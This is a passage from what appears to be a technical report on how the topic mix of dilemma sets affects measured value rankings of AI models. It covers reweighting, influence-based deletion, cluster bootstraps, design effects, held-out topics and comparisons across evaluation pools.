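The evaluator can still work out how much the missing topic could matter. Honesty wins 53.5% of its contests in the example pool. Suppose defence makes up 5% of the intended use. Honesty's rate would fall to 50.8% if it won none of the missing contests and rise to 55.8% if it won all of them, so it would keep its lead either way. But if defence makes up more than 6.5%, the evaluator can't tell from the pool which value leads and has to write some defence dilemmas.

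A topic with five dilemmas is nearly as bad as a topic with none. The evaluator can count each dilemma twenty times, but the result for that topic still depends on only five choices.

### Reversal shares in PRISM

PRISM covers seven domains equally, and *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* reports each model's defence results and its overall win rates for the top values. These figures are enough to calculate how large a share of the dilemmas would have to be about defence to change a model's top value. The calculations below are arithmetic on the published rates and don't appear in the paper.

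Because the overall rate is the average of seven domains, the average of the other six is

(7 × overall rate − defence rate) / 6

For DeepSeek V3.2, this gives 94.5% for universalism and 88.4% for security, so universalism leads by 6.1 points outside defence. In defence, security leads by 5.9. The two leads cancel when the weight on defence is

6.1 / (6.1 + 5.9) = 51%

The table gives the same calculation for all eight models. Leads are in percentage points, and a negative lead means the other value is ahead.

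| Model | Overall leader | Lead overall | Lead in defence | Lead in other six domains | Defence share at reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Universalism | 14.5 | 12.1 | 14.9 | None |
| Gemma 4 31B | Universalism | 9.1 | 1.5 | 10.4 | None |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Universalism | 4.4 | −5.9 | 6.1 | 51% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Universalism | 4.9 | −13.4 | 8.0 | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Lite | Security | 3.2 | 14.3 | 1.4 | None |
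| Mimo V2 Flash | Security | 4.2 | 20.0 | 1.6 | None |
| GPT-5 Nano | Security | 11.0 | 18.3 | 9.8 | None |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Security | 15.1 | 28.7 | 12.8 | None |

Defence currently has 14% of the weight. DeepSeek's top value would change only if that rose to more than half, which is unlikely in any general-purpose pool. Qwen's would change at 37%, even though universalism's overall lead is slightly larger for Qwen than for DeepSeek. Security's lead in defence is more than twice as large for Qwen, so each added defence dilemma reduces universalism's overall lead by more.

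For Claude Haiku and Gemma, universalism leads both in defence and in the average of the other six domains, so it stays ahead whatever weight defence is given. For the remaining four models, security leads in both, and giving defence more weight widens its lead.

Removing defence has more effect on two of those four models. Security's lead shrinks from 3.2 points to about 1.4 for Gemini and from 4.2 to about 1.6 for Mimo, so one domain out of seven accounts for more than half of each lead. The remaining leads are small enough to be due to chance. "Security first" is therefore a much weaker description of Gemini and Mimo than of GPT-5 Nano or Grok, although the paper puts all four in the same group.

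Giving medical dilemmas more weight might reverse the rankings for Gemini and Mimo, although giving defence dilemmas more weight can't. Six of the eight models rank universalism first in medicine, but only four rank it first overall, so at least two of the models that rank security first overall must rank universalism first in medicine. Those models aren't named in the paper, but Gemini and Mimo are the most likely because they have the smallest leads outside defence.

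Lower ranks can also change while first place stays the same. Claude Haiku, whose medical results are public too, ranks benevolence third and self-direction fourth overall. By the same arithmetic, these two swap places when medicine reaches 44% of the weight. Conformity would overtake tradition if defence reached 25%.

These shares assume that the domains are equal in size and that the other six keep equal weights among themselves as the defence share changes. The first assumption should hold closely, because PRISM planned the same number of scenarios for each domain and fewer than 1.5% of any model's responses were invalid. The paper rounds rates to one decimal place, but this has little effect on the results. DeepSeek's reversal share could be anywhere from 50.1% to 51.7%, and Qwen's from 36.8% to 37.7%.

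A more serious limitation is that a PRISM win rate covers a value's comparisons with all nine other values. Universalism can therefore have a higher win rate than security without beating it in direct comparisons, and the paper doesn't give the results of those comparisons.

For Qwen, each value's total losses limit how its direct contests could have gone. Each pair of values meets 45 times per domain, and each value has 405 contests per domain. Security lost about nine contests in the defence domain, so it must have won at least 36 of its 45 against universalism. In the other six domains, universalism lost about 118 of its 2,430 contests, so it must have won at least 152 of its 270 against security.

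Qwen's direct preference therefore also reverses between defence and the other domains. But the defence share at which this happens could be anywhere from about 11% to 63%, depending on which rivals caused the remaining losses. The 37% figure applies only to the ranking by average win rate.

Qwen and DeepSeek also wrote their own scenarios, so their reversal shares refer to different sets of defence scenarios. Defence scenarios written by someone else could give different reversal shares for both models.

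### Searching for the smallest deletion

Reweighting tests only the topics that the evaluator defined. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang and colleagues look for the smallest set of contests, regardless of topic, whose removal would change a Bradley–Terry ranking. They tested rankings of language models, sports players and sports teams, not values, but the method works on any contests.

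Trying every possible set of votes is infeasible. Chatbot Arena supplied 57,477 votes, so checking just the pairs would take 1.65 billion fits.

Huang and colleagues use an approximation from statistics instead. They give every contest a weight of 1 and calculate how fast the gap between two scores would change if one contest's weight moved slightly towards 0. This rate of change is the contest's influence. They then add up the influences of the contests that most support the leader to predict how the gap would change if all of them were removed.

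In an invented example, honesty beats harm avoidance in 505 of 1,000 contests. Its lead in strength is the natural logarithm of 505/495, or 0.0200. Each of honesty's wins contributes about 1/505, or 0.00198, to that lead. Removing ten wins should therefore leave a lead of about 0.0002, and removing eleven should reverse the ranking.

The evaluator then removes those eleven contests and fits the scores again. Harm avoidance now leads by 495 to 494, so the prediction was right. This second fit is essential because the influences are accurate only for small changes. Huang and colleagues report a reversal only if the new fit confirms it.

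With many contestants, the search starts with the pairs whose scores are closest and stops at the first reversal. On about 50,000 votes, checking the top places took under three minutes on a personal computer.

Removing two votes, 0.003% of the total, changed first place on Chatbot Arena. In both, one of the top two models had lost to a much weaker one on a programming question. The table shows how many contests had to be removed to change first place in some of the other rankings.

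| Ranking | Contests removed | Share of all contests |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| ATP tennis | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking may have been harder to change because the benchmark used 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. Close scores at the top also make a leader easier to overturn. When the researchers excluded all contests involving Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, overturning the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two.

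Removing only honesty's wins may not resemble a change in topic mix, which would remove its losses too. In the example with 1,000 contests, removing eleven is enough to reverse the order if honesty won all of them. If the evaluator instead removes a topic in which honesty wins 60% of contests, that topic must contain more than 50 contests to reverse the order.

Random deletions support this objection. Huang and colleagues ran 100 trials on each set of contests, removing a random 1% of the votes each time. On Chatbot Arena, where that was about 575 votes, the leader stayed first in 77 trials, although removing two chosen votes was enough to displace it. In the other eight sets they tested, the leader stayed first in every trial.

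The objection shows that the deleted share isn't an estimate of how often a new topic mix would reverse a ranking. The method is still useful for finding conclusions that depend on only a few dilemmas. If removing a few dilemmas puts privacy above fairness, an evaluator shouldn't put much weight on the order of those two values, whatever the topic mix.

The deleted dilemmas may also share a topic that nobody had defined. If they come from all over the pool, the two values are probably just close. If most of them involve a doctor hiding a mistake, the evaluator can define that plot as a topic, remove every dilemma with that plot, including those that went the other way, and check whether the order still changes.

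For value rankings, the evaluator should remove whole dilemmas instead of single contests, because one choice can produce a dozen contests. The approximation also helps with small groups such as seeds. A pool built from 1,040 seeds has 540,280 pairs, too many to refit one by one, but adding up the influences would quickly identify the few worth checking.

The ranking may still be fragile even if the search finds nothing. Several contests can have a large effect together although none stands out alone, and the approximation can then miss them, a problem statisticians call masking. The same problem arises with the medical and counselling dilemmas, where leaving out either topic alone does not change the ranking, but leaving out both does.

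## Resampling whole topic clusters

Reweighting and deletion show which changes to a pool would reverse its ranking, but not how much the ranking would probably have differed if the evaluator had written dilemmas about shipping and journalism instead of medicine and law. Ordinary error bars don't show this either, because they treat every dilemma as a separate piece of evidence.

### Why similar dilemmas carry less information

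Suppose a model reads ten dilemmas about a nurse who discovers that a colleague is stealing drugs. If it chooses to report the colleague in the first few, it will probably do so in most of the others, so the tenth answer adds little. Ten dilemmas about unrelated conflicts would reveal more about the model's priorities.

The design effect measures this loss. Take a cluster of m contests whose results each have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the cluster's average is then

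(σ²/m) × (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Independent contests would give a variance of σ²/m, so similarity multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(m − 1), which is called the design effect. This factor rises from 1 when ρ is 0 to m when ρ is 1, at which point the whole cluster carries only as much information as a single contest. Dividing the number of contests by the design effect gives the number of independent contests that would carry the same information.

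For wins and losses, ρ equals the variance of the clusters' true win rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall win rate. When p is 50%, a ρ of 0.02 means the clusters' true win rates have a standard deviation of about seven points. Differences of that size are common. In PRISM, Claude Haiku's win rate for security was 68% in medicine and 84% in defence.

Suppose a pool has 3,000 dilemmas, the number Chiu and colleagues tested, with one contest in each. If the dilemmas are split equally among nine domains, each domain has about 333. Assuming a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 0.02 × 332, or about 7.6, so the 3,000 dilemmas carry as much information as roughly 390 independent ones. Such a small correlation has a large effect because each dilemma shares its domain with 332 others.

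Writing more dilemmas for the same domains hardly helps. With 30,000 dilemmas, the effective number would rise only to about 440, and it could never exceed 9/0.02, or 450. Spreading the original 3,000 over 90 domains would raise the effective number to about 1,800.

Dilemmas from the same seed are probably much more alike, but each seed has fewer of them. With 1,040 seeds, the average seed has 2.9 dilemmas in the sample, so if ρ is 0.3, the design effect is about 1.6. A random draw leaves some seeds with more dilemmas than others, and the larger groups add more to the variance, so the actual design effect would be nearer 1.8.

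Both values of ρ are assumptions, but published results make the one for domains look reasonable. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) tested 20 models on 224 scenarios about cultural values, spread equally over seven themes. Each scenario offers a more secular or emancipative option and a more religious or obedient one. GPT-5 picked the option listed second, usually the secular or emancipative one, 40% of the time in education and 78.5% in family life. The published shares for each theme give a ρ of about 0.05 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.02 for Qwen3-Max and roughly zero for a Russian model called A-vibe. These estimates are rough because each comes from only seven themes.

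Asking a model the same question repeatedly is the extreme case of clustering. Didenko and colleagues ran every scenario 30 or 50 times at temperature zero, a setting at which models nearly always repeat their answers. The median ρ between runs of the same scenario was 0.985, and the design effects ranged from 22.7 to 50. Each model gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable responses, equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent ones.

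### Clustered standard errors

The design effect needs a single value of ρ. In practice, an evaluator can skip that step and calculate the standard error directly from the results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this method into language model evaluation from the social sciences. His formula starts with the ordinary standard error and adds a term for similarity within clusters:

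SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here n is the number of questions, s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over every pair of questions in the same cluster. A pair adds to the total if both scores are above average or both are below, and subtracts from it if one is above and the other below. If scores in a cluster are unrelated, the pairs roughly cancel out.

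For a value ranking, the scores could be wins and losses between two values. Suppose honesty and harm avoidance meet 100 times in each of seven domains, and honesty wins 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 times. Its overall win rate is 55%. If all 700 contests were independent, the standard error would be 1.9 points and the 95% interval would run from 51.3% to 58.7%. Honesty would appear to be reliably ahead, because the whole interval is above 50%.

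At a win rate of 55%, honesty should win 55 contests in each domain. The actual counts differ from 55 by −15, −10, −5, 0, 5, 10 and 15. With clusters this large, the formula is almost the same as squaring these differences, adding them up, taking the square root and dividing by the total number of contests. The result is √700/700, or 3.8 points, which is twice the ordinary standard error. The interval now runs from 47.6% to 62.4%, so harm avoidance might be ahead.

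Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three ability benchmarks. The largest difference was on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Variance is the square of the standard error, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test with only three or four questions per passage, clustering raised the standard error by 10%.

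His third benchmark, MGSM, contains the same 250 maths problems in ten languages, and its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The design effect formula gives a ρ of about 0.28 for that increase. Ten translations of a problem are a little like ten dilemmas from one seed, so the ρ of 0.3 assumed for seeds is at least plausible, although this result is about maths, not values.

### The cluster bootstrap for a value ranking

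Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average, but makes an exception for complicated estimators. A value ranking is one of these, because a value's rank depends on the results of every other value as well as its own. The cluster bootstrap handles this by repeating the whole calculation on redrawn pools:

1. Choose a way of grouping the dilemmas, such as by domain, archetype or seed.
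2. Draw clusters at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original pool. Some clusters will come up more than once and others not at all.
3. Build a new pool from the drawn clusters. Keep all of a cluster's dilemmas together, along with every contest that each dilemma produced. A cluster drawn twice counts twice.
4. Refit the Bradley–Terry scores, or recompute the win rates, and record every value's rank.
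5. Repeat this several thousand times.

The model doesn't answer any dilemmas again. The contests from a dilemma have to stay together because they all record a single choice.

The Python library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) has a function that resamples whole clusters to compute an interval for a model's score. Someone evaluating values would still have to write the code that refits the ranking.

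The results need more than one summary. Here is an invented example:

| Value | Rank in the original pool | 95% rank interval | Share of draws in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1 | 1–3 | 71% |
| Harm avoidance | 2 | 1–3 | 24% |
| Privacy | 3 | 1–4 | 5% |
| Fairness | 4 | 3–5 | 0% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 4–5 | 0% |

The rank interval covers the middle 95% of a value's ranks. Honesty is the most likely leader, but this pool doesn't establish that it comes first. The evaluator could safely rule out fairness and autonomy for first place.

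The evaluator should also report how often each pair of values keeps its original order, because rank intervals can make an order look less certain than it is. Suppose honesty and respect both have an interval of 1–4. If labellers usually list them together, their scores may move together from draw to draw, with honesty above respect in 95% of draws. Someone who saw only the intervals would probably think that either value was equally likely to rank higher.

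*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared a cluster bootstrap with an ordinary one. It ranked four language models by the quality of their research ideas, so its results aren't evidence about values. Each model read 200 groups of four related papers and proposed an experiment for each group. Another model judged the proposals in pairs, making six comparisons per group and 1,200 in total.

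When Wang and colleagues resampled whole groups instead of single comparisons, the intervals around the Bradley–Terry scores became 11% to 27% wider. The order of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 draws. The two closest models were 0.52 apart, and even the wider intervals spanned only about 0.3, so the extra uncertainty was too small to change the order. A 27% increase corresponds to a design effect of 1.6, about the same as in the example with 1,040 seeds. Large domains could widen the intervals much more.

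Perfect agreement between draws doesn't rule out other kinds of error. Wang and colleagues left 250 of the 1,200 comparisons out of the main ranking because the judge gave a tie or changed its verdict when the two proposals swapped places. Counting them as ties didn't change the order. But in the worst case, where the lower-ranked model won all of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have beaten GPT-5.2 in their direct comparisons, and DeepSeek-V3.2 would have beaten GLM-5. Redrawing the groups could not have revealed this possibility.

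### Are the topics a sample?

Resampling domains makes sense only if they represent a wider set of domains. Miller explicitly assumes that a benchmark's questions are a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, and that clusters are drawn independently from it. An evaluator who claims that a model generally favours honesty needs a similar assumption, because the claim covers domains that aren't in the pool.

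If a reader cares only about the seven domains in the pool, weighted equally, the choice of domains adds no uncertainty. The evaluator should then keep all seven in every draw and resample only the dilemmas within them. In the example where honesty won 55% of its contests, this gives an interval of 51.4% to 58.6%. The same 700 contests therefore show that honesty leads across these seven domains, but not that it would lead across domains in general.

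To find out how well the rankings of their 20 models agreed across GYROval's seven themes, Didenko and colleagues resampled the scenarios within each theme 2,000 times, keeping all seven themes each time.

Even when the domain shares are fixed, resampling should keep similar dilemmas together. In AIRiskDilemmas, each seed produced dilemmas in several domains, so an evaluator could resample seeds with all their dilemmas and then reweight the domains to their fixed shares.

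The domains in a dilemma set are rarely a random sample. Evaluators tend to choose familiar professional settings such as medicine, law and education, and resampling those doesn't show how a model would handle a quarrel between friends. If the missing domains differ from the included ones more than the included ones differ from each other, the cluster bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow for a general claim, and evaluators can't tell from the pool alone how much too narrow they are.

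### When there are only a few clusters

With seven domains, the cluster bootstrap can produce only 1,716 distinct pools, however many times the evaluator repeats it. Each domain has a 34% chance, or (6/7)⁷, of being left out of a draw, so the average draw omits about a third of the domains. Only 0.6% of draws include all seven.

Resampling whole topic clusters can make the ranking impossible to compute. If loyalty appears only in defence dilemmas, about a third of the draws contain no contests involving loyalty, and the Bradley–Terry fit can't give it a score. The evaluator should report how often this happens, since the draws that can be fitted all include defence and so cover a narrower range of topic mixes.

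One way to avoid the problem is to give every domain a random weight instead of redrawing domains. This method, called the Bayesian bootstrap, draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution with α set to 1. With seven domains, each weight has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, close to the 13 points in the ordinary cluster bootstrap, but no domain ever drops out completely.

Having few clusters also makes the intervals too narrow. In the seven-domain example, harm avoidance overtakes honesty in only 8% of cluster bootstrap draws, but seven domains are too few to measure precisely how much domains vary. A simple correction is to treat the seven win rates as seven observations and use the t distribution. The standard error rises from 3.8 to 4.1 points, and the interval widens to 45–65%.

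Didenko and colleagues cite a standard minimum of about 50 clusters from econometrics, though there is no exact number at which the problem disappears. They report that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. A pool with a thousand seeds easily passes any such threshold, but one with seven or nine domains doesn't.

#### Bayesian models

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated benchmarks whose true scores they knew. On small sets of clustered questions, both ordinary and clustered standard errors gave intervals that missed the true score too often. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right error rate at every sample size they tried.

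Their model assumes that each cluster has its own success rate and that these rates vary around an overall rate. A parameter d controls how much they vary, with a larger d keeping them closer together. The ρ in the design effect equals 1/(d + 1). The calculation uses many combinations of d and the overall rate, giving more weight to those that make the observed results more likely. The interval therefore includes uncertainty about how much clusters differ, which the usual formula leaves out.

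The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues generated their clustered data from the model it assumes. They also ran tests in which the data didn't match the method's assumptions, and report that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones.

But an evaluator should check these settings before copying them. The model's prior puts 95% of its probability on a d below 3, which means a ρ above 0.25. That may suit seeds, but it is far too high for domains if their ρ is about 0.02. Seven domains provide too little data to fully correct the prior, so the intervals would be much too wide. A prior with most of its probability on ρ below 0.1 would make more sense for domains.

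Bowyer and colleagues estimate success rates, not rankings, but an evaluator could extend the idea to Bradley–Terry scores. The strength of value i in topic k would be

θᵢₖ = θᵢ + uᵢₖ

where θᵢ is its overall strength and uᵢₖ is its departure from that in topic k. The evaluator would estimate the typical size of the departures from the data. If a value has only ten contests in a topic, the model would keep its strength there close to the overall one unless the results were extreme. The output includes many plausible sets of strengths, and ranking the values in each set gives the same summaries as the bootstrap.

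#### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every cluster in every draw. The evaluator first assumes that there is no effect, for example that honesty and harm avoidance are equally strong, and calculates how far each result departs from what this assumption predicts. In each draw, the evaluator tosses a coin for every cluster to decide whether to reverse the sign of all its departures, then recalculates the ratio of the effect to its standard error. The p-value is the share of draws in which this ratio is at least as large as in the real data.

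In the seven-domain example, honesty's win rates are 10 and 5 points below 50% in two domains, 50% in one, and 5, 10, 15 and 20 points above it in the other four, so the average difference from 50% is five points. Of all the possible combinations of plus and minus signs for these differences, 34% give an average at least five points from zero. The p-value is therefore 0.34, compared with 0.008 if all 700 contests were independent.

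*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (Kazemi, Popli and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study gender stereotypes. The researchers asked eight models who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks, and also had the models write scripts and other media about someone doing them. The characters in the scripts were male more often than the direct answers suggested.

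The study had 37,707 responses but only 22 clusters, one per task. According to Kazemi and colleagues, statisticians typically recommend a correction when there are fewer than 30 clusters. The wild cluster bootstrap raised the p-value for the main result from 0.00022 to 0.0018, so the conclusion held. In a stricter analysis that scored the direct answers on a coarser scale, the corrected p-value was 0.053.

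With very few clusters, the method can't produce very small p-values. Seven domains allow only 128 patterns of signs, so the minimum is 1.6% however consistent the results are. The method also tests one comparison at a time, so it suits a question about two particular values better than one about a whole ranking.

### Holding out whole topics

Another test is to fit the ranking on some topics and measure how well it predicts the model's choices in others. The usual version splits the contests at random instead of by topic. Tim ran that version on the data from Zhang and colleagues, holding out a tenth of the contests in each of 50 splits. Accuracy was 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 63.9% for GPT-4o and 62.6% for o3, all between the figures given earlier for Grok-4 (88.1%) and o4-mini (62.4%).

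These figures show that the scores capture something real, but a random split gives both parts the same topic mix. Suppose a pool is half medical and half workplace, and honesty beats harm avoidance in 40% of the medical contests and 75% of the workplace ones. Honesty wins 57.5% overall, so scores fitted to a random part of the pool always predict honesty and are right about 57.5% of the time. Scores fitted to only one topic do worse than random guessing on the other. If the evaluator uses only workplace contests, the scores predict honesty and are right in 40% of the medical contests. If the evaluator uses only medical contests, they predict harm avoidance and are right in 25% of the workplace ones.

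Random splits can also put near-copies of a question in both the training and test sets. If the neutral version and both biased versions of a question from Zhang and colleagues' pool passed the filters, a version in the test set would have a 99% chance of having at least one of the others in the training set. Accuracy may then partly reflect how consistently a model answers variations on one question. Keeping all versions of a question in the same set would fix this, but the two sets would still have the same topic mix.

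To hold out whole topics, the evaluator sets one topic aside, fits the scores to the rest and predicts the contests in the missing topic, then repeats this for every topic. The evaluator should compare the accuracy with that of a random split that leaves out the same number of contests, so that any drop reflects the change of topic rather than the smaller training set. With seven domains, the evaluator can publish all seven results, because an average could hide a ranking that predicts well in six domains and fails in defence.

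Holding out whole topics could help explain the low accuracy for o4-mini. If the model has only weak preferences and picks the stronger value about 62% of the time in every topic, then 62% is the highest achievable accuracy, and accuracy should stay about the same in held-out topics. If o4-mini has strong preferences that differ between topics, accuracy should fall in the held-out topics, and separate scores for each topic should predict new contests from the same topic much better than 62%.

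Tim reports two other tests of whether his scores carry over to new situations. In one, he used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI model holds long conversations with another to test its behaviour. He chose 20 pairs of values for which the scores predicted strong preferences, and the results mostly matched the predictions. The test changed the format and probably some of the subject matter, but pairs with large score gaps are the easiest to predict.

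Agreement was weaker for GPT-4.1-mini, possibly because the gaps between its value scores were smaller. For example, it scored "dramatic craft" 1.73 above "narrative restraint", which predicts that it will favour dramatic craft in 85% of contests. The gap was 7.10 for Grok-4, which predicts that it will do so in more than 99.9%.

The other test was closer to a new topic, and the scores mostly didn't predict the results. Tim took requests that models sometimes refuse and rewrote them to appeal to values that a model ranked highly. Across all the models, this didn't make refusals less common. The one exception was Grok-4 on a set of requests written by Claude, which he notes could be chance (p = 0.02). Training on what to refuse may override other priorities, so the result doesn't show that the scores are wrong for ordinary questions.

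Tim doesn't report a split by topic or a cluster bootstrap. His data and code are public, so someone else could run both, but they would first need to merge similar values. He ranked 3,302 values using 43,960 questions, an average of about 27 contests per value, and many of the values are specific to one subject. "Dramatic craft", for example, probably appears mostly in requests for stories, so holding out creative writing would leave few contests for estimating its strength. Merging the list into a few dozen broader values, such as the 26 that Zhang and colleagues use, would let each value appear in many topics. The topics would also have to come from text similarity or new labels, because the eight existing topic labels don't cover the whole dataset.

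## Comparing models on one dilemma set and across several

The topic mix of a dilemma set can change which of two AI models appears to give more weight to honesty, even if both face the same dilemmas. If they face different dilemmas, the model that gives honesty less weight can easily get the higher score.

### The same dilemmas for both models

Suppose models A and B answer the same medical and workplace dilemmas, all of which set honesty against harm avoidance. The table shows how often each model chooses honesty.

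| Model | Medicine | Workplace |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 80% |
| B | 55% | 60% |

If half the dilemmas are medical, A's overall rate is 60% and B's is 57.5%. If 80% are medical, A's rate is 48% and B's is 56%. A leads by 20 points on workplace dilemmas and B leads by 15 on medical ones, so B ranks above A overall when more than 20/(20 + 15), or about 57%, of the dilemmas are medical.

Using one pool ensures that neither model scores higher because it got easier questions. It doesn't prevent this reversal, which happens because the real difference between the models changes from one topic to another. Statisticians call that change a model-by-topic interaction. If A led by five points in both topics, there would be no interaction, and A would lead by five points in any mix of them.

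Bradley–Terry scores need more care than win rates, because each model's scores describe its values only relative to one another. Suppose the evaluator scales every model's scores to average zero. Honesty scores 2.0 for model A and 1.0 for model B, while harm avoidance scores 1.5 for A and 0.2 for B. A has the higher honesty score, but its scores predict that it will choose honesty over harm avoidance in only 62% of contests, compared with 69% for B. A model with firm preferences tends to have larger gaps between all its scores, which raises the scores of its top values. Comparing predicted win rates for a particular pair of values is safer.

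### Different dilemmas for each model

Comparisons between published rankings are harder, because different evaluators usually wrote the dilemmas. Suppose A chooses honesty in 50% of medical dilemmas and 80% of workplace ones, and B in 45% and 75%. A is more honest in both topics. But A's evaluator used a pool that was 80% medical, and B's evaluator used one that was 20% medical:

A: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%

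B: 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 75% = 69%

B appears to be 13 points more honest than A, even though A does better within each topic. A's better results raise its score by 5 points relative to B's, but its pool gives medicine 60 points more weight than B's does. Both models choose honesty 30 points less often in medicine than in other topics, so the extra weight lowers A's score by 18 points.

Standardisation removes the 18 points by applying the same topic weights to both models. With equal weights, A scores 65% and B scores 60%. Demographers do the same when they compare death rates in a country with many old people and one with few.

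The correction makes the scores less precise because it gives extra weight to the topic with the fewest dilemmas. If each pool has 500 dilemmas, A's workplace rate and B's medical rate each come from only 100. The 95% interval for A's five-point lead runs from about −2 to 12 points, even if the dilemmas are independent.

Standardisation also requires the two pools to share topics. If A's pool covers medicine and law and B's covers medicine and the workplace, only the medical results can be compared.

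The value labels also have to match. One labeller may count a doctor's silence about a mistake as a failure of honesty, while another counts only false statements. A model that never lies but often stays silent would then look honest in one pool and dishonest in the other. Relabelling both pools with the same labeller and definitions would fix this. The pools also have to match in which values they set against each other.

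Differences in difficulty are harder to correct, because two sets of medical dilemmas can describe very different situations. Suppose models A and B behave identically. Both tell the truth in 80% of medical dilemmas where the truth would only upset the patient, and in 30% where it could endanger the patient's life. If 80% of the medical dilemmas in A's pool are life-threatening, A's medical honesty rate is 40%. If 20% of those in B's pool are life-threatening, B's rate is 70%. Standardising by topic does not remove this 30-point gap.

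An evaluator can detect such a gap by running a third model through both pools. If its medical honesty rate is also much lower in A's pool, the dilemmas differ. Subtracting the third model's gap from the comparison gives a rough correction, but this assumes that A and B react to danger as the third model does. If A and B are both still available, it is better to run them on both pools. That isn't always possible, because companies retire models and some evaluators keep their dilemmas private.

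The wording and the form of the answer also affect the rankings. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred the value preferences of small open-weight models from the models' choices in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. They also asked the models for longer answers with arguments in order of importance, and recorded which values came first. The two sets of preferences correlated only weakly. A ranking based on forced choices may therefore differ from one based on written advice, even if the topics match exactly.

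Nair and Wang also compared longer answers containing 5, 10 and 20 arguments. Value preferences were generally less consistent across these lengths on survey questions about subjects such as crime and automation than on the everyday dilemmas. Nair and Wang conclude that the values a model expresses depend on the domain. But there were only 63 survey questions for 301 values, so much of the inconsistency could be noise.

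### When each model writes its own dilemmas

PRISM balances domains and value pairs, but each model wrote its own dilemmas, so the models didn't answer the same ones. When a model chose between a dilemma's two options, it already had information about which value each option represented.

In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee gives two reasons for having each model write its own dilemma text. It tests whether models can construct a suitable dilemma, and it avoids the risk that a human author might make one option sound more sympathetic. The risk is real, but when every model reads the same text, much of the slant may cancel out when the models are compared. If each model writes its own text, any difference in slant directly affects the comparison.

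Lee acknowledges that a model might write stories that make the value it favours look more justified, and argues that using five versions of each scenario partly addresses this. The extra versions probably don't help much, because a model that tends to make the security option look sensible could do so in all five, and its consistent choices would then look like evidence of a stable preference.

Having each model answer the others' stories would separate the two effects. Here is an invented example showing how often two models choose security:

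| Author of the stories | A's choices | B's choices |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 84% |
| B | 76% | 70% |

PRISM's design would produce only the 90% and 70% figures, a gap of 20 points. On the same stories, the models differ by six points. The other 14 points arise because A writes stories in which security is easier to choose. If a model chose security unusually often only in its own stories, that would be a sign of the bias Lee describes.

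In the published results, Gemma chose universalism more often than Claude Haiku overall but less often in defence. That could be a real reversal like the one between A and B, or Claude may have written defence stories with more civilians in them. Lee recommends adding a set of identical, pre-written scenarios, which would help to settle such questions.

Even when all models answer the same dilemmas, who wrote them may affect the comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote AIRiskDilemmas, and other Claude models may respond to its style differently than competing models do.

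### Rankings of ability under different mixes

How often a new topic mix reverses real comparisons between models on values isn't known. The best evidence comes from benchmarks of ability.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* tested 15 open-weight models on 32,954 English questions from the BenchHub collection. Of the 105 pairs of models, 29.5% ranked in opposite orders in science and in art and sports. For example, Mistral Small 3.2 beat Qwen3-14B by 61.1% to 45.8% in art and sports but lost by 71.4% to 79.0% in science. In a test covering only these two subjects, Mistral would lead unless science made up more than 67% of the weight.

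Models with similar overall scores often differed more on individual subjects. Among pairs of models within five points of each other overall, the median gap in overall accuracy was 1.24 points. When the researchers averaged the size of each pair's gap across subjects, ignoring which model was ahead, the median was 4.70 points.

The researchers also simulated different evaluators each building a test of 1,000 questions. They chose the questions in four ways, with 100 simulations: at random, stratified by subject, and to match the subject mixes of two existing evaluations, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MixEval but about a quarter of Chatbot Arena.

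On average, a model's accuracy varied by 3.39 points across the four methods in English and by 4.95 points on a similar set of Korean questions. The researchers compared each model's ranks under every pair of methods, which gives 90 comparisons per language. The ranks differed significantly in 53.3% of the English comparisons and 54.4% of the Korean ones.

The results show that the choice of mix moves models' ranks systematically, beyond the random variation from which 1,000 questions a test happens to include. The shifts found for half the models aren't necessarily large, though. With enough simulated tests, even a change in average rank from 4.2 to 4.5 becomes statistically significant, and the paper itself describes cases where the overall order of the leaderboard holds.

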